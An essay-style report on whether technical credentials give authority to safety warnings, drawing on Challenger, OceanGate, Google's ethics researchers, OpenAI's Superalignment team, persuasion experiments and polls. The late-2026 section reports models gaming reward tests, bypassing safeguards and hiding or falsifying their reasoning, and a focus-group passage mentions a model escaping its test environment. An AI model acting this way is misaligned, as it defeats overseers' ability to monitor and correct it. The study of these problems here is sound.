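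The engineers made their case to NASA in a teleconference, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed from testimony. They recommended waiting until the seals reached 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, when hot gas had got past a seal and blackened the grease behind it. But somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. When the others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get more data on how the seals behaved.

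The engineers had better evidence than they showed. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports the statistician Edward Tufte's criticism that they should have presented the seals' performance on every flight. Seals had been damaged on all four flights where they were at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be well under 1%. This supports the process explanation, although the engineers had only an afternoon to think about the charts, far less time than Tufte had.

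George Hardy, a senior NASA official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch but would not go against the advice of the contractor, Thiokol. The engineers therefore had something close to a veto as long as their company supported them. Thiokol's managers then asked to talk privately. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went on arguing, with sketches and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers reversed the recommendation. The Commission concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer.

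Lund knew just as much about rockets after he switched from thinking as an engineer to thinking as a manager. He testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. No engineer could have proved it, because the seals had held on every earlier flight, even when gas leaked past the first seal. NASA's launch director and three other senior officials, the people who most needed to hear about the argument, told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that if he had known, he would have waited for warmer weather.

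### How the engineers had come to accept the damage

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) looks back on a decade of research that drew on an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. She found that engineers and managers had agreed, flight after flight, that the damage to the seals was an acceptable risk, whereas the Commission's account reads like a contest between careful engineers and reckless managers. Each time a shuttle came back with damaged seals, engineers studied the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. The next safe flight seemed to confirm this and made slightly worse damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

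The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the analyses that justified earlier launches. One of them, Boisjoly, had warned of a possible "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo, which the Commission read as a desperate plea. Vaughan found that NASA used the word as an official category for the effects of a part's failure, and that more than 700 shuttle parts belonged in it. She writes that Boisjoly also considered the boosters an acceptable risk until the night before the launch.

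The case therefore offers both strong support for the knowledge claim and a reason to doubt it. The engineers were right about the cold, and Boisjoly was right partly because he had inspected the used boosters and seen how black the grease was. But years of working on the shuttle had taught the same people to tolerate damage that would have alarmed an outsider. An overseer who learned about the seals only from them would have learned to tolerate it too. NASA's safety inspectors were in roughly that position, since they heard about a problem only if the engineers considered it serious.

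The engineers did not all agree either. Vaughan reports that 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference and that the Commission called only the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching. Both accounts may be true, because some engineers probably supported the launch without saying so. When Vaughan sent him her draft, he complained, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because her theory explains why people came to accept the damage much better than it explains why he and Thompson resisted their own managers.

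In 2003 foam struck the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but NASA's managers refused. The engineers again had to show that there was a danger, this time before they could get the pictures that might have shown it. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven people. Vaughan recalls in *NASA Revisited* that the investigators brought her in and that she wrote a chapter of their report.

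### OceanGate and who counts as an engineer

The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, which built it. In January 2018 Rush had asked David Lochridge, his director of marine operations, to inspect the vessel. Lochridge was a submarine pilot and a qualified underwater inspector. He and his wife later described the inspection in a court filing, *Defendant/Counterclaim Plaintiffs' Answer to Complaint, Affirmative Defenses, and Counterclaims* (2018). They said Rush had called him "the best man for the job" and picked him because he had the most experience with submersibles.

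Lochridge's main complaint was that nobody had scanned Titan's carbon-fibre hull for flaws. Colleagues told him that the hull was too thick to scan and that OceanGate would rely on acoustic sensors to detect when it began to fail. He answered that such a warning might come only milliseconds before an implosion. He also wanted the viewport's test results, but his inspection report for OceanGate (2018) noted that the engineering director had refused to hand them over. Rush met him the next day and said, "No-one is dying under my watch - period", according to BBC's *Boss of Titan sub firm said*. OceanGate then dismissed Lochridge and gave him about ten minutes to clear his desk, according to his side's filing, quoted by Michigan Public (2023).

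When OceanGate sued Lochridge later that year, it used his lack of an engineering background against him. The company wrote in its complaint that "Lochridge is not an engineer" and that he had refused to accept what the lead engineer told him, in a passage quoted in Heavy's *David Lochridge*. Lochridge admitted in his answer that he was not an engineer, and added that OceanGate had hired him to keep crew and clients safe. He had not been one when Rush chose him for the inspection either. Lochridge testified in 2024 that OceanGate had also made him give talks to lend the project scientific credibility, and that he had felt like "a show pony". OceanGate presented him as an expert to potential customers and as an unqualified outsider once he objected, a shift that Gieryn's theory of boundary work predicts.

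After the disaster, by contrast, Fortune (2024) described Lochridge as a "veteran engineer", and New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) called him a former OceanGate engineer. People evidently readily call someone an engineer once he has been proved right about a machine.

Engineers who raised concerns at OceanGate did not fare much better. Tony Nissen, its engineering director when Lochridge made his inspection, testified in 2024 that he had refused to pilot Titan and had stopped it from going to the Titanic in 2019, and that OceanGate then fired him. Karl Stanley, who builds and pilots his own submersibles, heard the hull cracking on a test dive, also in 2019. In emails published as *OceanGate Operations* (2019), he urged Rush to find the defect before diving again, since a delay would at worst disappoint some customers and cost money. OceanGate replaced the hull after finding a visible crack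 in it, though Lochridge's earlier request for a scan had not persuaded the company to act.

The hull that imploded was a replacement that Lochridge had never inspected, but his criticism still applied. *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board found OceanGate had not tested Titan adequately and did not know it was damaged. But Lochridge was too pessimistic about the sensors. They recorded a change in the hull almost a year before the implosion, and OceanGate failed to work out what it meant.

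The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) called the deaths preventable. Investigators documented that OceanGate repeatedly dismissed or threatened staff who questioned safety, according to The Jerusalem Post. They also found that Rush "exerted full control over every facet of the company's operations and engineering decisions", as quoted in Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*. This strongly supports the power explanation, since Rush could dismiss an engineer as easily as a pilot.

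Rush's death also counts against the stakes claim. He told Lochridge that he had no desire to die and thought the dive would be "one of the safest things I will ever do". His own life depended on the product's safety, and he still misjudged it.

Lochridge tried to go over Rush's head in February 2018 by complaining to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency (OSHA, *OceanGate manned submersible Cyclops 2*, 2018). He and OceanGate settled out of court later that year, and the dives continued. Marine Industry News reports that Coast Guard investigators have since called for an agreement between the Coast Guard and OSHA on how to investigate such complaints.

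### Two researchers leave Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, were both accomplished technical researchers. Gebru had developed audio hardware and software at Apple before her work on Gender Shades, and Mitchell had led the research that introduced model cards. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned about the energy these models use, the prejudices the models absorb from internet text, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent writing for understanding.

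Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had said, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet her conditions. In December 2020 Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, and cited an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

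Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research and one of its most admired engineers, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Gebru had submitted it for review one day before it was due, when Google required two weeks. Her supporters said nearly half of Google's papers went to reviewers with a day's notice or less. An academic conference then accepted the paper after its own peer review. Dean may have been right that the paper left out relevant research, but authors usually fix such omissions by adding a few paragraphs.

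Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. It is quite possible that she broke the rules and Google was also glad to be rid of a critic.

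Google could hardly claim that Timnit Gebru or Margaret Mitchell lacked technical knowledge, so it objected to the quality of a paper, the tone of an email and the handling of documents. John McCarthy had likewise attacked Joseph Weizenbaum's politics and honesty instead of his programming. But the dispute at Google was also about discrimination, so it does not clearly show how a firm treats a technical warning.

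Gebru's reputation brought her support. About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 other people signed a letter of protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distress her departure had caused but did not offer her the job back. The employees who signed were about 2% of the parent company's workforce, and they had not threatened to leave.

### The end of the Superalignment team

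OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Sutskever helped to dismiss Sam Altman later that year, then supported his return. Leike had helped to develop the training methods behind ChatGPT. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

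Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". People who knew the team's work later said it had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

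OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, saying that this would spread safety work more widely. Microsoft had given a similar explanation when it closed its ethics team a year earlier. Altman had conceded Leike's criticism within hours, so it is hard to argue that Leike lacked credibility. But he did not control the computers, and the promise of computing power meant little because the people who made it also decided each request.

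Later that month OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee. Nobody outside the company knows whether Leike's criticism prompted this.

The resignations led more directly to a change in how OpenAI treated people who left. Journalists investigating the departures found that the company had asked former employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. The reporters had the documents, and the terms were hard to defend. OpenAI also gave up very little by dropping the terms, whereas giving Leike's team a fifth of its computers would have been very expensive.

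### Unreleased models in late 2026

In November 2026, the alarm came from inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that researchers had found the models difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

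Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. More capable models get better at cheating, and some bypass safeguards to earn a higher score. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models now sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. This weakens builders' claim to know their models, because they learn less about what a model will do from training it if it can mislead them.

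The insiders disagree about the remedy. Some think that researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Whether companies should keep their best models for internal use is also debated. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

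Mills does not say how many employees hold these views, and worried people are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the companies' public statements make the account more believable. Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Critics cannot dismiss these people on the grounds that they have never built anything.

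They still do not expect their standing to settle the matter. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit first, and several thought their leaders were out of touch with the danger, which fits MacKenzie's certainty trough. Neither spokesperson said who could refuse a release. They also did not say whether staff would have to prove a model dangerous or the company would have to prove it safe, the question on which Thiokol's engineers lost their argument.

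The article appeared on 24 November, so it is too early to know whether either company will act on the warnings. Unlike Boisjoly, the employees have the power to threaten to leave together, which OpenAI's staff used in 2023 to reverse a decision in days. But if only the most worried people left, as Leike did, the models would be left to less worried colleagues.

### When a warning worked

Inquiries examine disasters, so the best-known warnings are correct ones that people ignored, rather than ones that managers heeded or that proved wrong. At NASA, launch delays were so common that the press made fun of them. Vaughan notes that the same engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier brought about a two-month delay. Their technical standing was the same both times, so it cannot explain why only the first attempt succeeded. They opposed the Challenger launch the night before, with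 the countdown already under way, which was a much worse time to ask for a delay.

In 1978, the structural engineer William LeMessurier discovered that the Citicorp tower in New York, a skyscraper he had helped design, was weaker than he had thought, because the builders had bolted joints that he had meant them to weld. He calculated that the kind of storm that hit the city about once every 16 years could bring it down. When he told Citicorp's executives, they agreed to repairs almost at once, and welders strengthened the joints at night over the next few months.

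LeMessurier's expertise helped, but he also had a numerical estimate of the risk, which Boisjoly did not, and a repair that would cost far less than a collapse. His warning damaged his own reputation more than anyone else's, so nobody had reason to suspect his motives. The executives could keep the building if they repaired it. Some engineers have since doubted that the tower was in so much danger. The public learned of the risk only in 1995, which suggests that the people in charge were more willing to act on a warning when they could do so in private.

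The warnings that worked had little in common except that ignoring them looked worse for the company than acting on them. OceanGate could hardly take paying customers down in a hull with a known crack. When OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 over its researchers' concerns, Altman was already asking the whole industry to slow down. Technical skill helps people find a fault, measure it and propose a repair, which can make a warning much harder to ignore, but skill alone has mostly been enough only to get engineers heard.

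Builder credibility has protected engineers and scientists who raised the alarm mainly by helping them find their next job. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of his criticism, and Sutskever raised a billion dollars for a new company. Mitchell moved to another AI firm, and Gebru founded a research institute. But AI researchers are unusually sought after, and a rocket engineer in Utah in 1986 had far fewer employers to choose from.

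Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, another Thiokol engineer who had argued against the launch, testified to the Commission. Thiokol then moved both to lesser roles. Members of Congress protested, and the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly, who said colleagues shunned him, went on sick leave that summer and never returned to his job. The shuttle flew again in September 1988 with the new joint.

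## Experiments and surveys on whose judgement people accept

In an experiment, researchers can keep a decision or a piece of advice the same and change only what they say about its author. This isn't possible with past disputes such as those at Thiokol, where engineers once won a two-month delay and later lost the argument over Challenger. Psychologists have run such experiments for more than 70 years, but very few of the participants could have overturned a safety decision at a technology firm, which limits what we can learn from the results about builder credibility.

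### The same words from another author

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave college students articles on four disputed questions, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, and attributed the same text to different sources. Some students saw the submarine article credited to Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others saw it credited to Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Across the four topics, the net share of readers who moved towards the article's view was more than a fifth when the source was respectable and less than a tenth when it was not. Four weeks later the gap had almost gone, apparently because students remembered the arguments without connecting them to the source.

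Oppenheimer and Pravda differed in both knowledge and motive. Elliott McGinnies and Charles Ward (1980) varied expertise and trustworthiness separately, and found that a trustworthy speaker was more persuasive than an untrustworthy one, whether or not the speaker was an expert. However, in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Elizabeth Wilson and Daniel Sherrell (1993) found that expertise had larger effects than a source's other qualities. On average, differences between sources explained about 9% of the variation in persuasion, but this average covers only studies with a statistically significant result, so the true figure is probably lower.

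Arguing against one's own interest can also make a speaker more persuasive. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) found that a convicted criminal could be as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for giving prosecutors more power. An engineer who asks to delay a product she built has this advantage, while an overseer whose job is to find dangers and a founder who says the product is safe mostly lack it.

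Research on online shopping supports a mild version of the membership claim. *The effect of characteristics of source credibility on consumer behaviour* (Ismagilova, Slade and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 20 papers on consumer reviews. Readers found a review more credible and useful when its writer seemed expert, trustworthy or similar to themselves. However, taking a stranger's advice on a purchase is very different from letting a stranger halt your project.

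Most theories of persuasion predict that people rely on a source's credibility when they know or care little about the subject. *The Effects of Source Credibility*, a meta-analysis by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), found this pattern only among people who had no earlier opinion and could not form one from the message itself. Even then, the effect of credibility faded quickly. Engineers arguing about their own model already have opinions and can read the test results. If the finding carries over to firms, an overseer's credentials will matter less to these engineers than to colleagues in other departments, who may have to decide whether to sign a letter about a dispute they know little about.

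### How far people move towards an adviser

In a typical experiment on advice, people estimate a number, see an adviser's estimate and then give a final answer. Researchers measure how much of the gap they close:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

The weight of advice is how far people move from their own estimate towards an adviser's, so someone who starts at 100, hears 200 and settles on 140 has given the advice a weight of 40%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 346 such results from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The adviser's description was the only factor in the analysis that independently predicted how far people moved.

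Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a serious failure at 2% and an overseer puts it at 12%. At those average weights, the engineer would revise the estimate to 5.2% if the overseer seemed unqualified and to 6.8% if the overseer seemed expert. If the firm cancels launches above 6%, the overseer's perceived expertise would determine whether the launch went ahead. In most cases, though, a difference of this size would not change the decision. More strikingly, even advisers who seemed poor moved people almost a third of the way towards their estimates, and those who seemed good moved them not quite halfway. When two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, averaging their estimates is usually best, so participants generally trusted themselves too much.

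These experiments use many different signs that an adviser is good, and a career in building things is at most one of them. Dilek Önkal and colleagues (2017) separated an adviser's status from a record of accurate forecasts. A good record made people give the advice more weight, but high status did not. When participants without expertise could see both, the record tended to outweigh the status, as Goldman would want for a novice. Professionals were influenced by both. Engineers may therefore care more about an overseer's career than the public does, even when they have better evidence.

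Expertise also helps some people less than others. Melissa Thomas-Hunt and Katherine Phillips (2004) gave groups a decision to make and measured the influence of the most knowledgeable member. Men who knew more gained some influence, but women who knew more had less influence than other women, and their colleagues rated them as less expert. Groups whose expert was a woman also performed worse than groups whose expert was a man, presumably because they made less use of what she knew. Aparna Joshi (2014) found a less uniform pattern in real science and engineering teams, where recognition of a woman's expertise depended on who was judging her and on the mix of men and women around her. If technology firms are similar, hiring women with strong engineering records will not by itself give an oversight team as much standing as hiring men with the same records would.

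### Respecting the decider and liking the decision

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that most closely resembles a ruling by a technology firm's overseers. It tested whether people's acceptance of the removal of a Facebook post depends on who decides, comparing paid contractors, an algorithm, a jury of Facebook users and a panel of experts.

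The researchers began with 58 real posts that might break Facebook's rules on hate speech, misinformation or inciting violence. A separate group of 56 people said whether each post should come down, and the researchers selected nine that divided opinion. They then recruited American Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. After they removed careless answers, 93 people remained, split fairly evenly between liberals, conservatives and independents.

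Each participant saw four decisions, one from each kind of decider. The researchers randomly chose the post and whether the decider had removed it or left it up. Participants learned only at the end that no real panel or jury had made any of the decisions. For each decision, participants answered five questions, such as whether they trusted the decider and whether Facebook should keep using it. The researchers added up the answers to get a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

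The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 higher than the jury. It also scored a point higher than the contractors, but that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers had expected the jury to beat the experts because it was more democratic. Many participants distrusted other Facebook users, and 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views.

Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered far more. Scores differed by about 7.4 points between people who disagreed most strongly and those who agreed most strongly, four times the largest gap between deciders. Each step on the five-point agreement scale corresponded to almost 1.9 points, slightly more than the difference between the algorithm and the experts. Agreement alone explained about 27% of the variation in scores. The panel's advantage was about the same whether or not people liked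 its decision, so its expertise did not help it more when it ruled against them.

The panel's members had credentials in law, human rights, journalism and similar fields, but none in building a social network. The descriptions that participants read were short, and one participant asked, "what are the experts experts in?" Most seem to have been satisfied with the word "expert". The public may therefore accept overseers who have never built anything, provided they are described as experts.

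Pan and colleagues may have somewhat overstated the effect of agreement. One of their five questions asked whether people were satisfied with how the decider had handled the decision, and it is hard to be satisfied with a decision you think is wrong. But agreement had similar effects when they analysed the five questions separately. They also chose posts on which people disagreed sharply. A bigger problem is that the participants lost nothing if a stranger's post came down. An engineer loses a good deal when an overseer blocks their launch, so agreement might matter even more inside a firm.

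### Explaining a refusal

Overseers can control how they reach and explain a refusal, even though some people will dislike it. Research on procedural justice began with courts, where people who lose a case still often accept the verdict if they think they got a fair hearing. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 samples of people reacting to decisions, many of them employees facing layoffs, pay cuts or other changes at work. They found that fair treatment mattered most when the outcome was bad. People are quick to look for unfairness when they don't get what they want, and otherwise rarely ask how the decision was made.

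Jerald Greenberg (1990) studied factories where one manufacturer had cut pay by 15% for ten weeks after losing contracts. At one plant, managers explained the cut at length, showed the figures and expressed regret. At another, they announced it in a short meeting with little explanation. Theft rose at both plants, but considerably more at the second. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the workers had lost real money. However, each kind of explanation was used at only one plant, so the difference might have had other causes.

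John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt (2003) combined 54 samples in a meta-analysis of explanations. Explanations strongly affected whether people thought a decision fair and whether they cooperated or retaliated, and again helped more after bad news. Excuses, in which the decider points to circumstances outside their control, worked better than justifications, in which the decider appeals to a higher purpose. Safety staff naturally appeal to a higher purpose, for example by saying that safety matters more than the launch date. The finding suggests that a release committee would do better to say that the model exceeded a limit everyone had already accepted, which requires agreeing on the limit before the release decision.

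These findings support the process explanation, and they make OpenAI's failure to give its staff reasons in 2023 look especially damaging. But a fair process has limits. Pan and colleagues cite research in which people with strong moral convictions judged the US Supreme Court more by its rulings. Someone who believes, as Andreessen does, that slowing AI will cost lives may not care whether an overseer explains a delay politely.

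Courts also have goodwill that a new committee lacks. Political scientists use the term "diffuse support" for the goodwill that leads people to tolerate decisions they dislike. The Supreme Court had been building it up for two centuries when it settled the disputed presidential election of 2000. People complied quickly, and the court's standing did not measurably fall.

### Who delivers a warning about AI

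A few experiments have varied who delivers a warning about AI, and this has made little difference. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans short texts about AI and the environment. The texts were either praise for the energy AI saves or warnings about how much it consumes. The researchers attributed each text to a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read nothing.

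On a scale from −100 to 100, the warning lowered people's rating of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive text raised the rating by about 20 points with either messenger. Of the many outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger made a significant difference only to whether people would buy a fridge with AI in it. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance. However, the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so the contrast between the messengers was mild, and a test of builder credibility would need messengers who differed more.

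In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne ran an experiment with 2,049 participants on false information, using warning labels from the social media platform, other users, fact checkers or an AI. All four kinds of label lowered trust in the false claims, and the AI's labels worked only modestly better than the rest. Since an AI has no career, people were evidently willing to heed a warning from a source without one.

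In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and randomly gave each one of four texts. Three were by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article that did not discuss catastrophic risk. Readers liked Russell's text best, but none of the texts shifted opinions significantly. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, too few to detect a small effect. The texts also made different arguments, so any difference in readers' responses could have come from the arguments rather than the authors.

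A smaller study had the same flaw. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety. The researchers tended to prefer texts by people in their own field, and some said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. But they rated a talk by Gates, who was not an AI researcher, above an essay by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Several readers of the results pointed out that the best-liked texts also made less alarming claims. One reader proposed keeping the texts and swapping the names on them, as Hovland and Weiss had done. Gates thought this was a sound idea but doubted that she and Burns had enough time, money or access to researchers.

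Warnings from famous builders have had mixed success with the public. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had all warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. A few weeks later, the consultancy replaced the three men's warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. The new script was far more persuasive, and many participants were horrified. The consultancy also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to scripts at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is consistent with the cases in which engineers persuaded people more with a visible crack or a number than with their reputations.

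### Whom the public would put in charge

Polls measure what people prefer before anyone has made a decision they dislike. In a 2025 Gallup survey of American adults, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, also report that opinion was more divided on who should write the rules. About 54% wanted the government to write them, 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules and 16% would let each company write its own. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

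Later polls have found much the same. In July 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems. While 9% thought industry-drafted rules would mainly protect the public, 43% thought they would mainly benefit the companies. A month earlier, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 62% of likely voters preferred government-led standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. The institute asked 1,007 people to choose between pairs of policies, and its description of mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons, which probably increased support for them.

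These polls count against the stakes claim, at least as builders make it, because the public seems to regard a financial interest in AI as a reason for suspicion. But they do not show that people want overseers who have never built anything, since "independent expert" could easily describe an engineer who has left the industry. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, reports that one in five American adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, but that the sources others trusted included AI researchers at universities and non-profits. These researchers have technical knowledge but do not work for the companies they judge.

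People are also less sure whom to trust with power than these majorities suggest. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose some form of control, more than half preferred a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business, to control by private firms or the US government alone.

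Opinions of an overseer can also change with the party in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026, a year into a Republican presidency, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. The civil servants who would do the regulating had probably changed much less than their political leaders. Party loyalty appears to have affected trust here much as agreement did in the Facebook experiment.

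### An experiment on the people who can reverse a decision

The people who reverse safety decisions inside firms are engineers, managers and investors, who may respond quite differently from the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 about a book predicting that advanced AI would kill everyone. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% left thinking catastrophe more likely than when they arrived. None of the self-described experts did, and 20% of them thought it less likely. The survey matched before-and-after answers from only 89 people, who had chosen to attend, but it gives reason not to assume that engineers react as the public does.

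In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This could be because company staff know things that academics don't, because they have a financial interest in trusting companies, or because people who trust companies are more likely to work for them.

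Engineers' response to an overseer's record is hard to predict, because research on persuasion suggests they would care about it less than other people, while research on advice suggests they might care more. They are not necessarily hostile to safety work. In Field's survey, only 17% of AI specialists agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, though people who dislike the subject may have ignored the invitation.

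No published experiment seems to have given engineers the same safety decision and varied whether the person who made it had built anything. It would not be difficult to design. Each participant would read a realistic account of a model that is ready for release, with test results that leave some doubt. An overseer then either approves the release or delays it by a month. The account would give the overseer one of four careers:

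- an engineer who has trained large AI models
- a founder who has built a successful software company but never trained a model
- a specialist who has spent ten years testing other people's models without building one
- a lawyer with no technical background

Participants would say whether the overseer had the right to decide, whether they would follow the decision, and whether they would sign a letter asking the firm to reverse it. They would write down their reasons before seeing any question about careers, so researchers could count how many mentioned building experience unprompted.

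A strict version of the knowledge claim predicts that only the engineer will do well, while Collins and Evans's theory predicts that the specialist will do about as well as the engineer. Half the decisions need to be approvals so researchers can test Gieryn's prediction about when people bring up an overseer's career.

Researchers could test the rival explanations in the same experiment. To test process, they would give half of the participants the full reasons for the decision and the other half a single sentence. To test one part of the power explanation, they would tell half that the chief executive can overrule the overseer and the other half that nobody can. If giving full reasons mattered twice as much as the overseer's career, a firm would know to work on explaining decisions better before looking for a more famous overseer.

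The main obstacle is finding enough engineers. Researchers would need about 175 people per overseer, or 700 for all four, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two overseers, a fairly small effect. Testing Gieryn's prediction would take more people, because it concerns whether the penalty for not building is larger after a refusal than after an approval. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between those penalties would take about 1,400 people for just two of the overseers. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten responded, so recruiting 1,400 at that rate would take about 14,000 invitations. Showing each person several decisions would considerably reduce the number of participants needed.

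Saying you would sign a letter is also much easier than signing one, so a large firm could get better evidence from its own routine reviews. Many reviewers have both written software and done other work, so the firm could randomly choose which part of a reviewer's career to mention when it announces a decision. Every announcement would be true, and the firm could count how often teams appealed. Investors would be harder to study this way because there are few of them and they rarely see routine decisions, but a researcher could show them the written cases and ask whether they would press the board to intervene.

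## Statistical studies of whether practitioners make better overseers

Evidence that engineers prefer overseers who have built things would not show that such overseers make better decisions. A direct test would follow many overseers with different careers and count the dangers each one missed. AI firms have too few safety overseers for this and keep most of their decisions private. Hospitals, basketball teams, science funders and banks have more people to study and clearer results, though none of them closely resembles an AI laboratory.

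### Leaders who have done the work

Much of the evidence in favour of practitioners comes from Amanda Goodall, who studies what she calls expert leaders. In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011), she took the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three fields (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care) and checked whether their chief executives had trained as doctors. Hospitals run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality index, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Doctors ran only 235 of the country's 6,500 hospitals, but 16 of the 21 that excelled across many specialties.

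Goodall admits that the best hospitals may be more likely to choose doctors as leaders. The index also gives some weight to a hospital's reputation among doctors, who may think better of a hospital run by a doctor. In cancer care, the scores of doctor-led hospitals varied about four times as much as those of other hospitals, so a few outstanding hospitals probably account for much of the gap in the averages. They don't account for all of it, because the pattern held when Goodall used rank order instead of scores, and when she excluded hospitals that appeared on more than one of the three lists.

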